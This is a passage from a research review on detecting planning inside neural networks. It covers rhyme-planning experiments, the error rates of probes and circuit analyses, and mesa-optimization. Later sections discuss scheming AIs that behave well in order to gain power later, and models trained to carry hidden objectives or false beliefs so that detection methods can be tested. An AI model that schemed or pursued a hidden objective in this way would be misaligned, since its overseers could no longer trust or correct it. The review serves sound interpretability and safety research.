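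But the changed wording did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the changed lines, then let the model finish them while still pushing it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. They conclude that Qwen3 plans forward in couplets but shows little backward planning. The 14B model sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night", with a feature for "night" active before the phrase began. When they boosted features of this kind in simple stories, only about 10% of the resulting stories contained the word, made sense and had wording adjusted to suit it.

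Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method and more models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines ending in that sound, then used the difference between two sounds' averages as a steering vector. Adding this vector at the last word of the first line made every model switch to the new sound in many of its couplets. Only the models that were worst at rhyming produced the new sound much less often than they normally rhymed.

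Researchers looked for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model complete what remained. For example, they removed "trick" and left "And stood for years, enduring every". All 23 models produced the original sound more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new sound, the models completed it with that sound about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original sound.

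These findings conflict less than they appear to. Maar and colleagues tested whether a finished line makes its rhyme more likely than other rhymes, an effect that may come from a few words near the end. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new wording helped a model that they were already steering toward the new sound, and the steering may have left little for the wording to add. The experiments on Haiku suggest that the model had chosen a word before the line began, but neither of these tests shows that.

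The two groups of researchers also call different things a plan. The last word of the first line is part of the input, so if steering there turns "brick" into something that sounds like "rain", the model may simply attend to the changed word when it produces the rhyme. The line break has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there is better evidence of planning.

By that standard, few models plan. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, while Llama 3.1 8B could not be steered there at all. Maar and colleagues found a matching difference in the features. One Gemma feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". It was also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not after the second, when no further rhyme was due. The corresponding Llama feature responded to the rhyming words but was not especially active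 at the line break.

The steered Gemma models also seem to plan less specifically than Haiku. Maar and colleagues tried to make them end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. This changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering had on the rhyming sound. At the line break, these models may mostly represent a sound and choose the word later.

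### Where a plan can be read and where it has an effect

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the line break. They call a position planning-compatible if a probe can predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations there much better than from those at other positions, and a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from another poem redirects the rhyme.

In Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes trained on 1,000 couplets predicted the rhyme much more accurately at the line break than at the words after it. This advantage grew with model size in all three families. In ordinary text, however, a probe for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions from word frequencies alone. From these results alone, one could reasonably conclude that large models in general plan their rhymes at the line break.

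Ma and Rui then took pairs of first lines that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the first, inserted activations from the second, and counted how often the couplet rhymed with "fear". The table gives results for some of the 14 models when they replaced the activations of every layer at one position:

| Model | Rhyme redirected from the last word | Rhyme redirected from the line break |
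|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. The other models kept attending to the rhyme word, although a probe could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. This is probably because the line break attends to the word before it and copies its sound, but nothing later uses the copy. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is very large.

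In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Changing a single layer at the last word worked well for redirecting the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Changing the line break began to work at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the rhymes. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Passing only the altered rhyme word's effect through those heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the peak.

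Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later words from attending to the last word alone or the line break alone. It failed only when they blocked both. A researcher who blocked only the line break and saw no harm could easily have missed a site that the model uses.

Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's design or its training.

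### A choice of answer, or only of the next word?

Rhymes are an unusual case, so Maar and colleagues also tested questions with one-word answers. For pairs such as "an eye" and "a heart", they steered each model from one noun toward the other before it began to answer. This shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. When a question strongly suggested one noun, however, steering produced the other noun much less often than a direct question would have.

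A change of article could still be improvisation, because the steering might change the article directly and the noun might then follow to fit it. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B with a counting question. If there were seven keys and four are lost, the answer is "there are 3". Steering toward the answer 1 produced "there is" 93% of the time and the number 1 in 58% of cases. When they instead wrote "is" into the answer and let the model continue, it never answered 1. The steering must therefore have influenced the number itself, as the planning account predicts.

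The keys question was one of the best cases. Across all questions whose answer was 3, steering toward 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of answers and the number in 9.0%. In the opposite direction, steering changed the verb in 52.8% of answers and never changed the number, which looks more like a direct effect on the verb. So the model seems to plan on some questions, but the same method gives no evidence of planning on similar ones.

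*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes planning from improvisation. The researchers looked for planning features in Gemma 2 2B as it wrote code, which may require preparing for something more complicated than a rhyme.

### How far ahead, and toward what?

The plans in these experiments are short. An article comes one word before its noun, and in Ma and Rui's couplets the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. Evidence for longer plans tends to weaken when researchers intervene on the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the opening sentence of a story and asked for a next sentence that introduces an animal. Before the models had written anything, a probe could predict the animal fairly well in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 8B and 32B. But when the researchers replaced all the activations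 at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually its choice did not change.

The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but most small animals could have taken the fox's place. Something in the prompt makes one animal more likely than others, and a probe can detect this before the model has chosen an animal.

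How far ahead a model prepares may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studies models trained on artificial tasks. The researchers compressed each model's computation before its first output into a short code, then measured how much information the code contained about later tokens. For strings generated by a formal grammar, the code mostly contained information about the next few tokens. For a path-finding task, where an early wrong turn has serious consequences, it also contained a good deal of information about later steps. This method measures what can be read from the activations, so it has the same weakness as a probe. Research on GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds examines the same question in a model that acts over many steps.

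These plans specify a sound, a word or a number to help complete the current sentence. None is a goal in Ngo and colleagues' sense, a favored outcome that consistently guides a system's choices. For example, the Gemma feature for the "night" rhyme becomes inactive once the couplet is finished. There is also little sign of a general planner that could take on any goal. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to answering questions, and Hanna and Ameisen describe Qwen3's abilities as piecemeal, learned separately for each task common enough to be worth learning.

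All of the language models in these experiments are well behind today's best, and several of the abilities grew with size, so larger models may plan further ahead. Training may matter too. When a model learns from existing text, the text corrects each wrong prediction before the model predicts the next word. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an", so the mistake never leaves it with a sentence it can't finish. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where it must continue from the words it chose earlier, may put more pressure on it to plan.

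## How often do tests for planning mislead?

Tests for planning can detect a plan that the model doesn't use, or miss one that it does. Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme in Llama 3.1 70B with a probe at the line break, although the model didn't use that information there. Gemma 3 27B does use the rhyme information at the line break, but they saw no effect when they replaced its attention heads there one at a time.

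Doctors face both errors with any diagnostic test, and they describe the test by two rates. For planning, the false positive rate is how often a test reports planning in networks that do not plan. The miss rate is how often it reports none in networks that do. When a test finds planning, the odds that the network plans change by a factor of

likelihood ratio = (1 − miss rate) / false positive rate.

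When it finds none, the factor is the miss rate divided by (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose the robot's engineers think there is a 20% chance that it plans its route. Here is what four tests with invented error rates would tell them:

| False positive rate | Miss rate | Chance of planning if the test finds it | Chance of planning if the test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 5% |
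| 40% | 20% | 33% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 70% | 43% | 16% |

The tests in the first and third rows both detect 80% of planners, so the miss rate alone cannot distinguish them. But the third-row test also reports planning in 80% of the networks that do not plan, so its result gives no information about whether a network plans.

Nobody has published a false positive or false negative rate for any test of planning in neural networks. A rough guess at the false positive rate still limits how strongly a positive result can support planning, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that rate. If at least 10% of non-planners would pass a test, one positive result can raise the odds that a network plans by at most tenfold.

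### Finding planning that isn't there

A large enough probe can work out an answer that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same probes on these labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorizing them word by word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

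| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the second could memorize almost anything. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

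A control task only tests for the shortcut it imitates. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label in every context, so the best possible probe for the control task is a pure memorizer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation patch taken from a model's written reasoning will work. Patches from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early the activation came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat this control. A probe for plans could similarly do well just by detecting how far a game has progressed.

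A probe sometimes detects information that was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The paper compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It also cites similar false discoveries by methods that look for features, circuits and causal structure.

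One recommended check is to rerun the whole analysis on random networks of the same design and count how many score as well as the trained one. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. Jenner and colleagues made a simpler comparison with random networks in their study of Leela, a chess network. But a random network can't play chess, so scoring higher than one shows that training produced the information the test detects, not that the trained network uses it to plan. To estimate false positives, one would want to test networks that play well without planning.

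Researchers also tend to choose inputs that seem to need planning. Jenner and colleagues kept about 2.5% of their puzzles, and Lindsey and colleagues published successful cases. This is a sensible way to find planning if it exists, but a test's false positive rate can only be measured on cases without planning. Ma and Rui ran their probes on ordinary text partly for this reason.

Searching through many features creates more chances for error. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call a feature a planning feature if it passes two checks. First, the words the feature promotes most must include one that the model writes later. Second, subtracting the feature must remove that later word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. When Gemma 2 2B wrote code to sort a list by item 1 of each entry, it put a comma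 after the list's name to make room for that instruction. Suppressing the features for "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

The researchers had to search 20,000 to 30,000 active features for each word, and some will promote a later word by coincidence. Some features passed both checks even though only one of the ten words they promoted most appeared later and the other nine had nothing to do with the task.

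Another of their examples looks like a false positive, at least in part. The model had to write a function for the tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The method traced the model's plan to write the "2" back to a feature at the word "find", near the start of the instructions. Activations at a word cannot depend on later words, and the model had not yet read what to find. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but the feature cannot have been part of a plan for this formula when it first became active. Features later in the text may still have been part of one.

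Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seemed to represent the planned word in general, not only when a model was planning. Even models that performed badly on the "a" or "an" task had such features. A test that only counted them would therefore find planning in models that cannot use it.

### Rules that look like an algorithm

A network may produce the right answers through a set of parts, known as a circuit, that doesn't follow a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a circuit in Llama 3 8B that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on simple arithmetic, but its individual neurons followed crude rules. One neuron was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raised the probability of 158.

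Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such patterns. The figure may be too high, because they listed the patterns by inspecting the neurons and counted any overlap above 60% as a match. Still, the circuit's high overall score did not show that its parts were rules of thumb.

A bundle of rules may also look like planning in chess and code, as Cruz warned about the chess network Leela. One control is to test a network on inputs far from its training data, where a bundle of rules should fail and a general procedure should still work. The Sokoban network passed such a test by solving levels with seven boxes after training on four. It failed on long zigzags, but only because its plan faded, so failure on unusual inputs does not prove that a network lacks a planner.

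A complete account of a mechanism may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in an average of 536 ways.

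They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

None of the networks Méloux and colleagues trained had only one circuit interpretation. Larger networks had more interpretations, and training on several tasks at once reduced the number. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why the problem would disappear in them.

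An engineer may not care which explanation is true if they all predict the network's behavior equally well, but the explanations can differ on whether the network plans. On one explanation, a Sokoban network compares two routes, and on another, it extends routes by local rules until one wins. Picking the simplest explanation did not settle the matter in the XOR networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions, which can distinguish explanations that fit the first interventions equally well, and reporting all the explanations that remain.

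The scores used to choose between circuits are another source of error. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a common score often ranked the worse of two circuits higher, as judged by performance on new inputs. For one discovery method, this happened in 24.4% of comparisons when the researchers filled the removed parts with activations from other inputs, and in 46.2% when they used average activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole network components consist largely of the same components whatever the task, so a "planning circuit" of this type might be mostly components that aren't specific to planning.

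### Missing planning that is there

Every test assumes something about what a plan looks like inside a network. The Sokoban probes put weight on channels that did not cause the moves, so using the probes to edit the network understated how much it relied on its plan for the player. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, two-layer probes gave inconclusive results about long-range planning. The researchers blame the difficulty of predicting one very large set of activations from another, so they switched to compressing the activations first.

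Nainani and colleagues test for features that promote a particular later word. Their test would probably miss a plan for something less specific, such as a sad ending. It also excludes plans for any word already in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to that word.

A plan can also be spread over several parts, so that changing any one of them does nothing. After replacing single heads in Gemma 3 27B had no effect, Ma and Rui replaced several at once. Replacing the three that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes. A researcher who stopped at three would have concluded that these heads did not carry the rhyme.

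Ablation can fail for a related reason called the hydra effect, in which other parts of the network compensate for the part researchers removed.

Finally, a network may plan on some inputs and not on others. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that Gemma 2 2B had solved. Their method labeled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave no clear label to the other 36. On the carrot couplet, the same model ended its line with "habit" and showed no sign of planning, so a researcher who tried only that couplet would have concluded that it doesn't plan. If a network plans on 13 inputs out of 60, even a perfect test of five randomly chosen inputs would find no planning about 30% of the time.

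There is some evidence that the planning and improvisation labels reflect a real difference between tasks. The base version of Gemma 2 2B, which was not trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This would make sense if planning tasks are harder, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

### Test cases with a known answer

To measure a test's error rates, researchers need networks that they already know do or don't contain a planner. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two ways to build networks with a known mechanism: compiling a simple program directly into the weights, and training a network to follow a chosen algorithm. Researchers could then run the test on some networks that contain a planner and others that solve the same puzzles by fixed rules, without knowing which are which. They would need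 many networks, because a test that raised no false alarms on 20 non-planners could still have a false positive rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence for methods that trace circuits. It compares three of them on InterpBench, a collection of small networks with built-in circuits. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the methods' errors, and the methods added an average of 0.44 to 0.85 false connections per network. These are errors in tracing a known circuit, which is a different task from deciding whether a network contains a planner.

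Other researchers build known behaviors into language models. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car, based on ten pieces of information. An automated investigator sees ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict the rest. Researchers could build a planner or an unintended objective into a model in the same way and count how often a test detects it.

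However, planted behavior may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 models that had been further trained on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference indicated the subject of the training. An automated investigator with access to these traces identified the general objective in 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

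Broad training of the kind used to make chat assistants left little or no trace. Adding a small amount of unrelated text to the narrow training greatly weakened the traces, though in some models it also weakened the planted belief. A test that finds 91% of planted objectives could therefore find a much smaller share of those that arise during ordinary training.

Planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which shows which words the activations favor, improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also reviewed 11 earlier projects with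 planted behavior and found that only one had fully checked whether the activations still looked natural.

A test that works on compiled networks may not work as well on trained ones. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) notes that its planted mechanism involved few interactions and that the researchers had the right units for describing them, while natural mechanisms may offer neither advantage. Similarly, a compiled planner would keep its plan in a form its makers chose, and a test designed around that form should do well on it. Networks that learned to plan in training, such as the Sokoban network, would be more realistic test cases, but researchers cannot be certain of the right answer for them and still have not settled whether the Sokoban network searches.

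## Does finding a planner make a goal-directed explanation of a failure more likely?

Suppose the engineers have an error-free test for planning, and it finds a planner in the robot that keeps leaving by exit B. They now know that the robot works out its route in advance, but not whether it was trying to reach B, because a robot trying to reach A would plan its route too. Finding a planner makes the goal-directed explanation more probable only if planners are more common among robots that pursue a wrong exit than among robots that reach one by accident or habit.

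### Why a planner might be a warning sign

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that does its own searching. Under the paper's definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the optimizing.

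Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn a high reward. If it produces a mesa-optimizer, the network's own search has an objective that nobody specified. That objective can agree with the programmers' reward throughout training and diverge from it later. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the blue doors, or it might reliably find its way to the red objects.

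A reflex could also draw an agent toward red things, but it would not take the agent around a wall to reach them. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective. On this view, planners are worrying because they can pursue a wrong aim competently. Finding a planner also removes one reason to doubt the goal-directed explanation, because by Ngo and colleagues' definition, a system has a goal only if it predicts where its behavior will lead.

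Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce such networks without anyone intending it. One is that the world is varied. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Training has P bits to spend, and the network must cope with N situations that each need a different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself, and it divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

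(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

The network's own search counts in full in every situation, while training has to spread its work across all of them. Here is how this works out if P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², which are invented figures:

| Number of situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
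| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, search adds almost nothing with two situations, but with 200, training does best by putting its whole budget into the ability to search. They say the model makes many questionable assumptions.

Their other reason is compression. Training tends to favor simple solutions, and a general search procedure can be simpler than a long list of answers. A list of every turn in a complicated maze is long, but a method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. A training process that strongly favored short programs might therefore produce a network that can solve every maze, even if trained on only one.

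These arguments don't apply to every task or network. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce search for that game. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to discourage search, because it would favor rules worked out in advance. They expect memory to encourage search, because it lets a network continue a computation over several steps.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. But Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their small Sokoban network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. As evidence, they cite its planning process and its path channels, which they compare to a learned value function.

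This network is one of the best-documented candidates for a mesa-optimizer, but the claim is more convincing for its planning than for its objective. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to have an explicitly represented objective, whereas this network's preference for short routes comes only from the way its routes grow. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the learned value differs from the training reward in "benign ways", because it leaves out the penalty for each move. The network has no known harmful goal, and it failed on long zigzags because its plan faded, not because of the difference between value and reward.

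### Does training favor search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) disputes the compression argument. Search here means evaluating several candidates and returning the best one. Human programmers prefer short programs, and often write searches, because their own time costs more than the computer's. Training looks for the weights that give the best results within fixed limits on steps, calculations and memory. A search would use computation that the network could have used for better rules, so the network may learn a large set of rules even if a search would take fewer lines to write down.

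If this is right, the learned-habit explanation should get a higher prior. But Vendrov allows that training may still produce search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving random mazes. His argument also doesn't cover control, in which a system compares the present state with a desired one and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does. A network could therefore steer toward an outcome without searching, like the robot that follows the beacon at exit B.

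johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that critics had too narrow an idea of search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't list many possible trips and score them. They find a gap in their calendar and pick a store near wherever they will be. He defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in one of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for achieving it. Such a process can save computation by first solving an easier version of the problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in deciding which corridors to try first. Search also breaks a problem into smaller problems, which favors a single procedure that accepts many different goals.

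Vendrov commented that johnswentworth's post had made him substantially more likely to expect search in trained networks. He added that the point about smaller problems applies only to recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly. Most language models are transformers, which don't do this within a single pass. He still rejected the compression argument because training usually favors small weights, which he thinks is different from favoring short descriptions. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said he had mathematics hinting that the two might be nearly equivalent, but the commenters did not settle the question.

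The Sokoban results fit both positions. The network is recurrent and the puzzle leaves little room for shortcuts. Both conditions favor search, so the results are a poor guide to whether training has produced search in a language model.

### Planners also fail in ordinary ways

Planning also helps a system reach the intended goal. If training rewards robots for reaching A, it will favor robots that plan good routes to A, and some of these will still end up at B by mistake. As systems become more capable, more of them will probably plan, so finding a planner will be weaker evidence about any particular failure.

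The game-playing networks show that a planner can fail in several ways without pursuing an unintended outcome. KataGo walked into the circular trap because it misjudged the position. Without extra thinking time, the Sokoban network sometimes pushed a box before its plan was ready. Leela seems to reject some winning moves because a habit of avoiding sacrifices overrides what its look-ahead found. The robot could fail in the same ways if its map were wrong, if it planned only as far as the next junction, or if its habit of turning left overrode its plan.

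Each of these failures needs a different repair. Correcting the map would fix the first robot and longer planning would fix the second, but neither would help a robot that has a good plan and doesn't follow it.

### Goals without a separate place in the network

The compression argument suggests a network with an identifiable search procedure and objective. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* calls this clean goal-directedness. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its knowledge and reasoning. Changing the contents of the slot would redirect the engine. In messy goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. It may be hard to say where the goals end and the beliefs and abilities begin.

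Carlsmith thinks that people act partly by planning and partly by impulse. They can work out how to do a job they have never done before, but they also grab a cookie without having decided to. An experienced bond trader may do better by instinct than by reasoning about every deal, though the same instincts would fail in another market. Similarly, training on a limited range of tasks may favor fast rules over explicit reasoning, even in very capable AI systems.

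Messy goals also make it harder to measure ability and motivation separately. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while the other enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion gets in the way. A score that divides performance by ability, like the one Everitt and colleagues used, would have trouble separating his ability from his motivation, since his compassion affects both.

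A messy system may have no separate planner, even if its behavior consistently leads toward an unintended outcome. Carlsmith notes that messiness doesn't remove worries about alignment, since people are messy and still seek power. But he suggests that scheming may require a cleaner kind of goal. A scheming system behaves well because it has calculated that this will help it gain power later, so it has to reason about consequences. Finding a planner would therefore matter more to someone who suspects scheming than to someone investigating a robot that uses the wrong door.

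Even a clean search could be hard to recognize. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that a search needn't run through complete plans. Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as a single unit, and a player can look for threats that any good plan must deal with. A network that searched through threats might never represent a list of candidate moves, so a test for such a list could miss the search. They suggest also looking for the search's target, which should be separate from the search procedure because a procedure that can handle many problems must receive its target as an input.

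*Searching for Searching for Search* is more pessimistic. It tries to define search broadly enough to include methods as different as testing random guesses and repeatedly halving a list of options. Its definition covers any process that keeps updating a set of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points until it settles on one action, which is too broad to help researchers know what to look for. The post also argues that many kinds of search don't imply an overarching goal, so finding search in a system might not reveal what the system is aiming for. It proposes looking for smaller steps, such as scoring or eliminating options, but doubts that even this is worth the effort.

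The Sokoban work gives some support to looking for smaller steps. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain the network's failure on long zigzags from such steps alone, although it is still debatable whether the whole process counts as search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that most networks will contain a mixture of rules of thumb and search-like abilities that gradually improves as models get stronger, so no clear red flag would mark the point at which a model starts to optimize. It compares these networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on instincts shaped by years of slower analysis. It also predicts that even networks trained on chess or mazes will not repeatedly apply one simple procedure, as a human-written search does. The Sokoban network comes close to doing this, but it is not a fair test because the post says its arguments would need rethinking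 for networks with more recurrence. One commenter cared less about how much optimization happens than about what kinds of work a network does and "towards what ends".

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system behaviorally goal-directed if assuming a goal helps predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if its internal workings divide into a goal and a process that pursues it. A maze-solving program could use good rules of thumb or try the paths systematically, and an observer might not be able to tell which.

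The post conjectures that behaviorally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed, given complicated enough goals and varied enough environments. If so, the engineers could infer a planner from the robot's behavior alone. One commenter objected that the two programs in the maze example would behave alike only in the mazes somebody had tested. This means the internal difference has consequences, which engineers can look for by testing the programs in new mazes.

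In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither kind of goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Their main objection to behavioral measures is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs toward cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and each added detail gives a slightly different goal. Other agents make measurement even harder. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

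Rajcic and Søgaard object to mechanistic measures because different networks can implement the same goal in completely different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, since a mouse could be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". They cite research in which mice seemed to represent their progress through a task rather than the goal itself, so a probe for a destination might find nothing.

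Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved classifying points, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance, and the researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

This is weak evidence for Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion. Their probes use raw weights, while most research on plans examines activations. In a network with hidden layers, reordering the units changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so a probe may fail to match two networks that work the same way. They acknowledge that their probes could be at fault. Sorting points is also very different from pursuing an outcome over many steps.

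The Sokoban networks are a better test of whether researchers can find the same thing in different networks. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four other networks with different weights and found the path channels in them automatically, by measuring how well each channel predicted future moves.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about describing goals is harder to answer, because no experiment can rule out every more detailed version of a goal. But an investigator usually has to choose between a few explanations that predict different things. The engineers can move the charger beside exit B to find out whether the robot's goal is the exit or the charger. Two people who agree on what each explanation predicts will agree on how strongly the result favors one over the other. Their conclusion still depends on which explanations they considered, as it did when Orseau and colleagues compared agents with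 devices.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch systems act in realistic simulations, which is similar to the engineers' tests of the robot in altered buildings.

### What was the maze network heading for?

Mini and colleagues did not find a planner in their maze network, but they learned a lot about why it failed to reach the cheese. The mazes had no loops, so the network never had to compare two routes to the same square, but it did have to choose between the cheese and the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training.

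Mini and colleagues tested the eleven cheese-tracking channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. They did this in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network's most probable move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly by representing where the cheese is, but they also carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

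Representing the cheese's location is different from being attracted to the cheese. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to do so. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the network's input, so it probably changed the network's representation of the maze rather than the strength of its attraction to the cheese.

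A similar vector for the top right corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. In a clean system with a single setting for each goal, turning the setting up or down should have opposite effects. The maze network looks more like Carlsmith's messy kind, with several influences that different situations trigger.

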